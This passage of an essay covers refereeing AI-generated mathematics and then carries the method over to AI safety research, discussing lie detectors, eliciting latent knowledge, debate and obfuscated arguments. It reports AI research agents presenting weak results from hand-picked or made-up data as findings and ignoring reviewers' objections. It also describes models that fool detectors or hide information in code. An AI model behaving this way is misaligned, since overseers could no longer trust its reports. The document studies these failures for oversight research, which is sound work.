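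Within a day, OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts affected by the sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. Leech and colleagues count 14 other proofs that needed repairs, and call this normal for mathematics at the frontier.

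A referee can also certify less when a manuscript depends on other unconfirmed manuscripts. One paper in the release deals with Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its 62-page proof relies on two other new results from the same release, which Leech and colleagues listed as unconfirmed. A referee who found no fault in the proof could therefore certify only that the answer follows from those two results. By contrast, the release's 199-page paper on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function has a Lean proof. Its formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of zeta, so a referee can check it for hidden hypotheses in a few minutes.

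In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) called the release "an act of industrial pollution of the mathematical ecosystem". In 1979 they and Alan Perlis had argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which they read it, criticise it, generalise it and absorb it into their own work. That process depends on scarce human attention. DeMillo and Lipton think that posting hundreds of dense manuscripts ensures that readers will fall behind, and that posting a result is not the same as submitting it to the process.

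The argument that referees' attention is scarce is strong. Harvard FAS reports that 30 mathematicians spent two days in June refereeing the second set of First Proof answers. Four systems had attempted ten questions, so there were at most 40 answers. If every mathematician worked both days, each answer took at least a day and a half of a specialist's time. At that rate, 722 manuscripts would take more than 1,000 days of specialist time, and many are probably much longer than a First Proof answer.

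DeMillo and Lipton's broader claim, that separating solving from understanding leaves only "dead logical artifacts", is less convincing. Dana Moshkovitz and several colleagues understood the main idea of the Unique Games proof within the month. A Lean proof also saves much of the attention that refereeing normally takes. But DeMillo and Lipton are right that specification, or stating formally what one meant to prove, is a weak point. The 1979 paper had already argued that the step from an informal requirement to a formal one must itself be informal, and Buzzard's first question about any Lean proof is about the same step.

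There is also a good case for releasing such work. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford argues that the goal should be to enlarge public mathematical knowledge, whether people or machines make the discoveries. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, adds that if AI proofs stay private, several groups may pay to rediscover the same argument. A public collection would record what others have tried, what they have checked and what has failed. Mathematicians advising OpenAI described the release as "the beginning, not the completion", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*.

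However, a Japanese news report, ビジネス+IT's *「OpenAIとの協力を停止せよ」人間中心とAI共存で数学界対立*, describes a call by the Association for Human Mathematics to stop cooperating with OpenAI. The association sees the bulk release as a show of power rather than a contribution to scholarship.

An advisory group of mathematicians took a middle position a week before the release, after receiving more than 600 replies to a survey. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asks AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. If companies do obtain significant results, it asks them to release those results as soon as possible and to help pay for the work of understanding them, without directing that work. This seems about right, since withholding a manuscript doesn't make it easier to referee, but a company that creates hundreds of papers for others to check should share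 the cost.

### The Yang–Mills committee

OpenAI arranged a more deliberate review of its proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and part of a Millennium Prize problem is to prove that it exists as a mathematical object. Without being asked, OpenAI took the proof to five theorists. David Gross chaired the group, and the others were Michael Douglas, Igor Klebanov, Nikita Nekrasov and Arthur Jaffe. Jaffe had co-written the official description of the prize problem, so he was an unusually good judge of whether a formal statement matched it.

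In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were comparing the definitions and problem statements in the Lean version with the standard ones, and the Lean version with the informal treatment. The five started with these comparisons instead of reading the proof from the first page, and left the computer to check that the steps were valid.

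In their fourth statement, on 25 November, Douglas and colleagues reported that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory it constructs is Yang–Mills theory. To take a simple case of such weakness, a theorem stating only that some theory satisfies the general axioms for quantum fields would be true but almost worthless, since theories in which particles never interact satisfy them too. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. The committee also found that the submission did not properly credit the earlier work its construction relies on.

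The committee withheld the material while it worked, which angered many mathematicians. Lausson's *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (2026) reported on 5 November that the committee hoped to release the Lean version the following week, but that the 1,147 pages of written material would have to wait. Days later, Lausson's *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* (2026) reported that a release on GitHub was still missing a part.

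Douglas and colleagues still think a short, fixed delay is useful, because readers then get the proof together with an account of what it establishes. But they accept that the group applying such a policy shouldn't also set it. So on 25 November they released everything else they had, marking each item as unassessed and listing the problems they already knew of. This label is worth copying because readers can see the work at once without mistaking publication for approval.

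Other reviewers can also follow the committee's order of work, which was to check the statement first, then write a test that a too-weak theorem would fail, and finally trace the sources. The committee's staffing is harder to copy, because five leading specialists spent weeks on one problem and the October release covered 372 of them.

### Sorting a thousand manuscripts

When there are too many manuscripts to read, an automatic check can prioritize them for human review. Suppose 1,000 manuscripts arrive and 50 contain a circular argument or an undisclosed equivalent-strength assumption. Suppose also that the check flags 80% of the faulty manuscripts and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones.

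The check flags 40 of the 50 faulty manuscripts and misses the other ten. It also flags 95 of the 950 sound ones. Although the check is fairly accurate, fewer than a third of its 135 flags are right, because there are 19 sound manuscripts for every faulty one.

Suppose a second check, equally accurate and independent of the first, examines the 135. It flags 32 of the 40 faulty manuscripts and about ten of the 95 sound ones. People then have about 42 manuscripts to read, and about three-quarters of those are faulty. But the second check has cleared eight faulty manuscripts that the first caught, so 18 now get through.

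Another option is to run both checks on all 1,000 manuscripts and have people read every manuscript that either check flags. In the table, we assume that people recognise every fault in what they read.

| Arrangement | Manuscripts to read | Faulty ones among them | Faulty ones missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 135 | 40 | 10 |
| Second independent check, on the flagged manuscripts only | about 42 | 32 | 18 |
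| Two independent checks on every manuscript | about 229 | 48 | 2 |

The second row suits a journal that is short of referees and will have other chances to catch mistakes. The third suits a result that many others will build on. In either case, people should first read the manuscripts on which most others depend, since one sign error invalidated three papers in October.

These figures assume the checks are independent, and two AI reviewers often aren't. If the second check uses the same model and instructions, it may repeat the first verdict every time. Rereading the 135 flagged manuscripts would then leave all 135 flagged, and running both checks on every manuscript would miss ten faulty ones instead of two. A more realistic second check might repeat the first verdict on half of the manuscripts and judge the rest independently. Rereading would then leave about 88 flagged, 36 of them faulty,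 and running both checks on every manuscript would miss six faulty ones.

Anyone who wrongly assumes that separate readings miss faults independently will trust the cleared manuscripts too much. The repeated readings described in the previous section mostly missed the same faults, which suggests that such dependence is common.

Reading a random sample of the cleared manuscripts gives some idea of what the checks miss, but the sample has to be large. After one check, 865 manuscripts are clear, and ten of them are faulty. A referee who read 100 of the 865 at random would have about a 29% chance of finding none of the faulty ones.

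### What authors should supply

Referees would need less of this sorting if authors disclosed what their arguments depend on. An author, or the company running the agent, could attach six things:

1. The problem in its original wording, and the exact statement that the argument proves.
2. A list of every unproved assumption, including those in the hypotheses or definitions of a Lean file, with the places where the argument uses them.
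3. The hardest new step, the lines that prove it, and any earlier paper in which the idea appears.
4. The formalisation status of each main result.
5. The model, the prompts, the time and the cost, together with the number of similar problems on which the model failed.
6. The name of a person who understands the argument and will answer questions, or a plain statement that there is none.

The search for earlier papers and most of the last three items come from *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*. It suggests, for example, that an author might describe a proof as formalised except for standard results that specialists accept. The October release only partly met these requests. OpenAI gave the total number of problems, but Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the proofs.

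The number of failures matters because it affects how many bad proofs a referee should expect. Suppose that the model wrote a faulty proof for each of the roughly 3,600 problems that it did not solve, and that an internal check let 1% of these through. About 36 bad results would then have reached the release, a tenth of its 372 problems. If the model had attempted only 400 problems, the same check would have let through almost none. (These are invented rates, and a Lean proof of the right statement would remove the worry for the results that have one.)

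*Axioms for physical reasoning* (Douglas, 2026) is a good model for the list of assumptions. It formalises the Seiberg–Witten solution of a relative of Yang–Mills theory, for which no rigorous proof is in reach, by deriving the solution in Lean from a short list of named physical postulates. Lean can then list the postulates that any given result used, so readers who distrust a postulate can see what they would lose without it. An agent could likewise declare its own key assumption as a named axiom instead of a hypothesis.

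Referees still need something readable. Ken Ono, the founding mathematician of Axiom, says in Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) that the company aims to pair human-readable proofs with Lean versions. Kostakos would replace the research paper with a 1,500-word brief and an unlimited machine-verifiable appendix, so that people judge whether the work was worth doing while models check the record. The brief is a sensible place for the list of assumptions. But this division of labour could miss an equivalent-strength reduction, which can pass every mechanical check and still look worthwhile. Someone has to be responsible for judging how hard the key assumption is.

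### Wording the verdict

A referee who accepts the reasoning can choose among four verdicts. If a step is false, none of them applies, and the referee should report the error as usual.

| Verdict | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | Every premise is an accepted axiom or a theorem with its own proof | The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis |
| Conditional on a weaker assumption | The argument needs something unproved that is clearly easier to establish than the conclusion | A theorem that still needs a computer check of 5,040 small cases |
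| Conditional on an equivalent or stronger assumption | The argument needs something at least as hard to establish as the conclusion | P ≠ NP, from the claim that no fast three-colouring method exists |
| Circular | A premise is the conclusion in other words, or its only support uses the conclusion | The limit of sin x / x by L'Hôpital's rule, with the textbook derivative of sine |

"Weaker" in the second verdict refers to difficulty, not logical strength. This is a judgement, so the referee should give a reason for it, such as a finite calculation that someone could run or a method that has already settled similar cases. When there is no good reason either way, it is better to write "conditional on an assumption of unknown difficulty" than to guess.

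The verdict should also record whether the author disclosed the assumption. It should be worded clearly enough that people repeating it don't turn "the argument does not prove the theorem" into "the theorem is false".

Ito and Seiler handled this well after E. T. Tomboulis announced a proof of quark confinement, the statement that quarks never appear alone, for a version of Yang–Mills theory on a grid. They commented publicly that the proof "depended on a claim which remains to be proved", to prevent confusion about whether confinement on the grid was an established fact. In *Further discussion of Tomboulis' approach to the confinement problem* (2008), they recall that comment, set out the gaps in detail and discuss how one might fill them, without saying that confinement fails or that the approach is useless.

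A good verdict is short enough for others to quote accurately. It names the assumption and its strength, carries a date, and says which parts the referee checked. For the invented agent that cited Robin's inequality as a standard bound in early 2026, it might read:

> As of 1 March 2026, this manuscript shows that Robin's inequality implies the Riemann hypothesis, a result Robin proved in 1984. It does not prove the inequality, which it wrongly cites as an established theorem. Robin showed that the inequality and the hypothesis are equivalent. The verdict is "conditional on an equivalent assumption, not disclosed." The referee checked the main argument and the citation to Robin, but not the numerical appendix.

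## Applying the method to AI safety research

The verdict on Robin's inequality could be exact because Robin had proved it equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. AI safety research has few such theorems, and many of its central terms, such as "deceptive" and "trustworthy", have no agreed formal definition. A reviewer can still map a safety argument and ask how hard its key assumption is to establish, but will usually have to judge the answer rather than prove it.

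AI agents already do safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents invent training methods to reduce ten known failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods clearly reduced the failures and beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Public benchmarks already measure failures like these, so bad ideas score poorly. But no benchmark can score a claim about how future, more capable systems will behave, so a reviewer may have little more than the argument to judge it by.

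Arguments in AI safety research often assume something very close to what they are meant to establish. A plan to have one AI system supervise another needs a supervisor that people can trust, but building a trustworthy system was the original problem. A plan to train a model against a lie detector needs a detector that works on lies people can't catch. If a plan begins "give the system a goal that captures what people want", writing that goal is most of the work.

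### An invented proposal

Suppose an agent submits this plan for making a model honest:

1. Collect 10,000 answers from the model, some honest and some lies, to questions where people know the truth.
2. Train a detector that reads the model's internal activity and tells the lies from the honest answers. On new answers of the same kind, it is right 99% of the time.
3. Train the model further, with a penalty for every answer that the detector flags.
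4. The resulting model does not lie to its users.

Step 4 makes a claim about every answer the final model will give, but the evidence in step 2 covers only the original model's answers to questions people could already check. The argument therefore needs two premises that the agent doesn't state. The detector must work on questions where people don't know the truth, and it must keep working after step 3 has trained the model against it.

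The key assumption is therefore that the detector catches the final model's lies, including those that would fool people. This assumption is roughly as strong as the conclusion. If it holds, training would penalise every lie, and the conclusion follows in a line or two. Conversely, anyone who had a capable model that never lied could ask it whether another model's answer was a lie, and so detect any lie it could recognise. The 99% figure is independent evidence, but only about checkable questions. The plan does better at offering new methods, because researchers can train models to lie in known ways and test whether a detector catches the lies.

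A reviewer can look for a setting in which steps 1 to 3 all succeed and step 4 is false. For example, the model's internal activity might include one signal for "this is false" and another for "a person checking this would call it false". The two signals would agree on the 10,000 answers, because the checkers knew the truth. A detector that learned the second signal would score the same 99% as one that learned the first, but it would miss lies that fool the checkers. Step 3 would then remove only the lies that people could catch.

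The agent could answer this objection with an experiment that gives the checkers false evidence on some questions where the researchers know the truth, then tests whether the detector's output matches the truth or the checkers' answers. If it matches the truth, that would be evidence against the objection in this setting, though not in every other. If the agent replies only that the detector recognises lies, it has restated the key assumption. As written, the plan depends on an unstated assumption that is probably about as hard to establish as the plan's goal is to achieve.

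### Christiano's method

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI models from human feedback, routinely does this kind of search. In a 2021 essay on his research methodology, he describes proposing an alignment method and then trying to tell a plausible story in which it goes badly wrong. The story doesn't have to be likely, but it must be specific and consistent with what people know about machine learning. If he finds one, he changes the method or drops it. This takes only thought, so he can do it years before anyone could build the system.

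The best-known example is a December 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, which Christiano wrote with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu at the Alignment Research Center. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's cameras will show. If a thief took the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the cameras, the predictor would forecast video that appears to show the diamond in place, even though its internal activity contained the information that the diamond was gone. The problem is to train a reporter, a second component that reads this activity and truthfully answers "Is the diamond still there?"

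Training the reporter on cases where people know the answer isn't enough, for the same reason that the lie detector could fail. In those cases, a reporter that translates the information inside the predictor gives the same answers as one that predicts what a person watching the video would say.

The report proceeds as a game between a builder, who proposes a training strategy, and a breaker, who describes a case where it fails. Three of the exchanges go roughly like this:

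| Builder's strategy | What it assumes | Breaker's case |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI to help the people who label the training cases | With enough help, people can recognise every theft | Some thefts fool even these people, and the reporter learns to say what they would say |
| Prefer the simplest reporter | Translating the predictor's knowledge is simpler than imitating a person | The predictor describes the world so differently from people that translation is the more complicated task |
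| Reward answers that are useful to a second AI system | Useful answers must be true in their ordinary sense | The reporter hides the useful information in a code, and the plain meaning stays wrong |

A reviewer could easily accept the first strategy by mistake, because better labels do help. But the strategy solves the whole problem only if no tampering can fool the improved labellers, and tampering that fools people was the original problem. The builder has moved the difficulty from the reporter to the labels. In early 2022 the center offered prizes for new strategies and received 197 proposals. It gave prizes to 32 of them, but none was a complete solution.

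The method sets a harsh standard, because the world a breaker describes may turn out to be impossible. XORSAT refuted Deolalikar's argument outright because it has a fast algorithm. A breaker's story shows only that the proposal needs a further assumption to rule that story out. That assumption may be true and even easy to test, so a reviewer should write it down before deciding whether to reject the proposal.

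### Obfuscated arguments

In 2020 Elizabeth Barnes and Christiano described a kind of argument that lacks the target a breaker needs. They were studying debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them. One debater splits a claim into subclaims, the opponent picks one to challenge, and they repeat this until the disputed claim is small enough for the judge to check. The hope is that the judge never has to follow the whole argument.

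Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, explain what goes wrong using an example from Barnes about prime numbers. Let x be the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. A fast test shows that x isn't prime without finding its factors. (A simpler test of this kind works on 15. If 15 were prime, 2¹⁴ would leave remainder 1 when divided by 15, but it leaves 4.)

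A dishonest debater claims that x is prime, divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into 1,000 ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. Exactly one of these 1,000 claims is false. The honest opponent knows this, but neither debater can tell which one it is, because nobody has an efficient way to factor numbers like x. If the opponent challenges a claim at random, there is a 99.9% chance that the claim is true, and the dishonest debater can then defend it through the rest of the debate. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, arguments like this arose in Barnes's experiments without anyone designing them.

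Separate evidence about the conclusion, like the fast test for x, helps here. If that evidence is strong enough, a reviewer can reject a long argument without finding the bad step. The removal test doesn't help, since all 1,000 premises are equally necessary and look equally easy, and checking a sample of the steps doesn't help much.

### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by giving the opponent an easier job. The prover, Alice, still breaks her claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, only has to give each subclaim a probability of being true, rather than find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim where she thinks Bob's probability is too high or too low, and says which.

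In the same argument with ten ranges instead of 1,000, Bob answers that exactly one of the ten claims is false, and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He gives each claim a 90% chance of being true, but the chance that all ten are true is zero, which fits his view that x isn't prime. If Alice picks a range and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 if the claim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. On average she gains nothing, and to do better she would need to know something about where the factor is.

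The main theorem shows that for any strategy a dishonest Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward low and needs only moderately more computing power than hers. It also shows that an honest Alice can win against any Bob, as long as she can answer every subquestion and her argument is stable.

Stability limits how much small errors in the subclaims can affect the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being judged wrongly, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. If ten of those 40, picked at random, were flawed and their results reversed, the studies would split evenly. Each of the 40 would have a one-in-four chance of being wrong, and the majority would be certain to disappear, so ρ is 4. The argument about x needs all ten of its subclaims. A one-in-ten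 chance of error in each can make the argument certain to fail, so ρ is 10. With 1,000 ranges, ρ is 1,000.

An honest Alice's average reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the breakdown. With three levels, that is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 when ρ is 10. The smaller this reward, the more debates it takes before training can favour honest answers over dishonest ones.

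Stability seems weaker than the goal, which is to get true answers to questions that people can't judge directly. A reader can often see whether an argument is stable without knowing whether its conclusion is true. If no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects the claim, so it usually errs by rejecting true answers rather than accepting false ones. This tends to happen with mathematical proofs, because one false step ruins them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use the protocol only for arguments from uncertain evidence.

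More of the difficulty lies in two other assumptions. The theorem treats human judgement in the last round as the truth, so it gives no protection in the diamond case, where the person has seen a faked video. It also shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. The procedure that constructs the strategy needs the true answers, so nobody can run it, and ordinary training would have to find something as good. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state the theorem's conditions openly and name systematic human error among the problems they want future protocols to address. Their result deals with obfuscation under those conditions and leaves most of the larger problem unsolved.

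Their paper also shows why definitions matter. An earlier preprint's main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. The mistaken definition limited changes in conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one subclaim given others. The corrected definition limits changes in each subclaim's probability taken alone, so it also has to cover errors that occur together, such as those in ten studies that share a faulty instrument. Three of the coauthors found and fixed the error.

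### Circular experiments

Much safety research consists of experiments, and these can be circular too. In 2009 Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and three colleagues described this fault in brain imaging. They defined circular analysis, or double dipping, as using the same data to select what to analyse and then to analyse it, when the result isn't independent of the selection.

For example, a scanner might record 1,000 spots in the brain, none of which responds to faces. Because of random noise, the 50 spots with the largest readings will average about two standard errors above zero. A researcher who selects those 50 and reports their average has measured only the effect of selecting them. In a fresh scan, the same spots would average about zero. The usual remedy is to select the spots with one half of the data and measure them with the other.

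Kriegeskorte and colleagues examined 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 42% of the papers, and another 14% gave too little detail to tell. Expert referees therefore often let this fault through. Some of the affected papers may still be right that an effect exists, because a circular analysis can also exaggerate a real effect.

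In machine learning, the model that supplies the training data often also grades the results. Dawei Li and colleagues named this problem preference leakage in 2025. They trained smaller models on text from several large ones, then used the large models as judges, and found that each judge tended to favour the models trained on its own text. Training directly against a judge is even riskier. If the agent with the lie detector reported that the final model triggered it only once in 10,000 answers, it would have shown that step 3 reduced detections, but perhaps nothing about lying.

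Chen and colleagues' agents faced a similar risk because they optimised their methods against public safety benchmarks. A gain on those benchmarks alone would be weak evidence, but Chen and colleagues also report that the best methods generalised. A reviewer should ask which data, measures and judges the researchers chose after seeing results, and whether any test remained that had not influenced the method.

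### How well people and models judge such work

Everything so far relies on someone who can tell a strong proposal from a weak one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well people and models do this. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 safety research proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

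At first, when one researcher preferred a certain proposal to another, researchers from the other pair shared that preference 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, agreement reached 68% for preferences held with strong confidence. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only strong-confidence preferences with a gap of at least two points, which left 92 pairs of proposals with an estimated agreement of 77%. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

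Baig and colleagues chose pairs on which people should agree and then reported the agreement. This is mostly not circular, because they selected each pair using one researcher's scores and measured agreement with the scores of others. They did use those same researchers to show that the filters worked, which may have raised the 77% slightly. But the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, so careful experts might agree more.

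The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice 60% of the time. This may be little better than guessing. On 92 pairs, a guesser's score has a standard deviation of about five percentage points, so if all 19 models guessed independently, the best would score about 60% on average. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it used more computing time, which is some evidence of real ability. But Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. AI reviewers have done much better on mathematical proofs.

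The models seemed to favor proposals that answered their questions well, a bias that is especially relevant to hidden assumptions. Each proposal answered a question, such as how to anticipate attacks that no one has designed tests for, and both researchers and models were instructed not to focus on how well it did so. When both proposals answered the same question, how well they answered it still appeared to drive the models' choices 42% of the time. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs. An equivalent-strength reduction answers its question perfectly because it assumes the answer, so a reviewer with this bias would probably rate it highly, though TASTE doesn't test this directly.

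Models do far better when experiments can expose their mistakes. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight fixed AI research problems and had them design experiments, which a separate coding agent ran. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, beat the best human attempts. It reached the same score with less than half as much experimental compute, although the uncertainty is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times less. A false assumption soon leads to a poor result in that setting, but it can go unnoticed indefinitely in a proposal about systems that don't exist yet.

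Larger tests of judgement are possible, but their labels may be worse. For *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and labelled them with the reviewers' soundness scores. Conference reviewers disagree a great deal. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that when NeurIPS, another large conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them.

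Kirgis and colleagues instead used judges who had spent months on the exact question. They took the research questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. The original authors graded the agents' papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They complained, among other things, that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. The agents had tested their hypotheses on small datasets that they had picked by hand or made up, then presented weak negative results as real findings.

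Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Stronger models have appeared since. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, reproduced nearly all the same faults.

The agents had sent their drafts to AI reviewers throughout, and these reviewers raised many of the objections that the authors later made. Over dozens of rounds, the reviewers never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and continuing with the same approach. Disclosing an unproved assumption in a caveat is better than hiding it, but a reviewer still has to check whether the agent weakened the conclusion to match.
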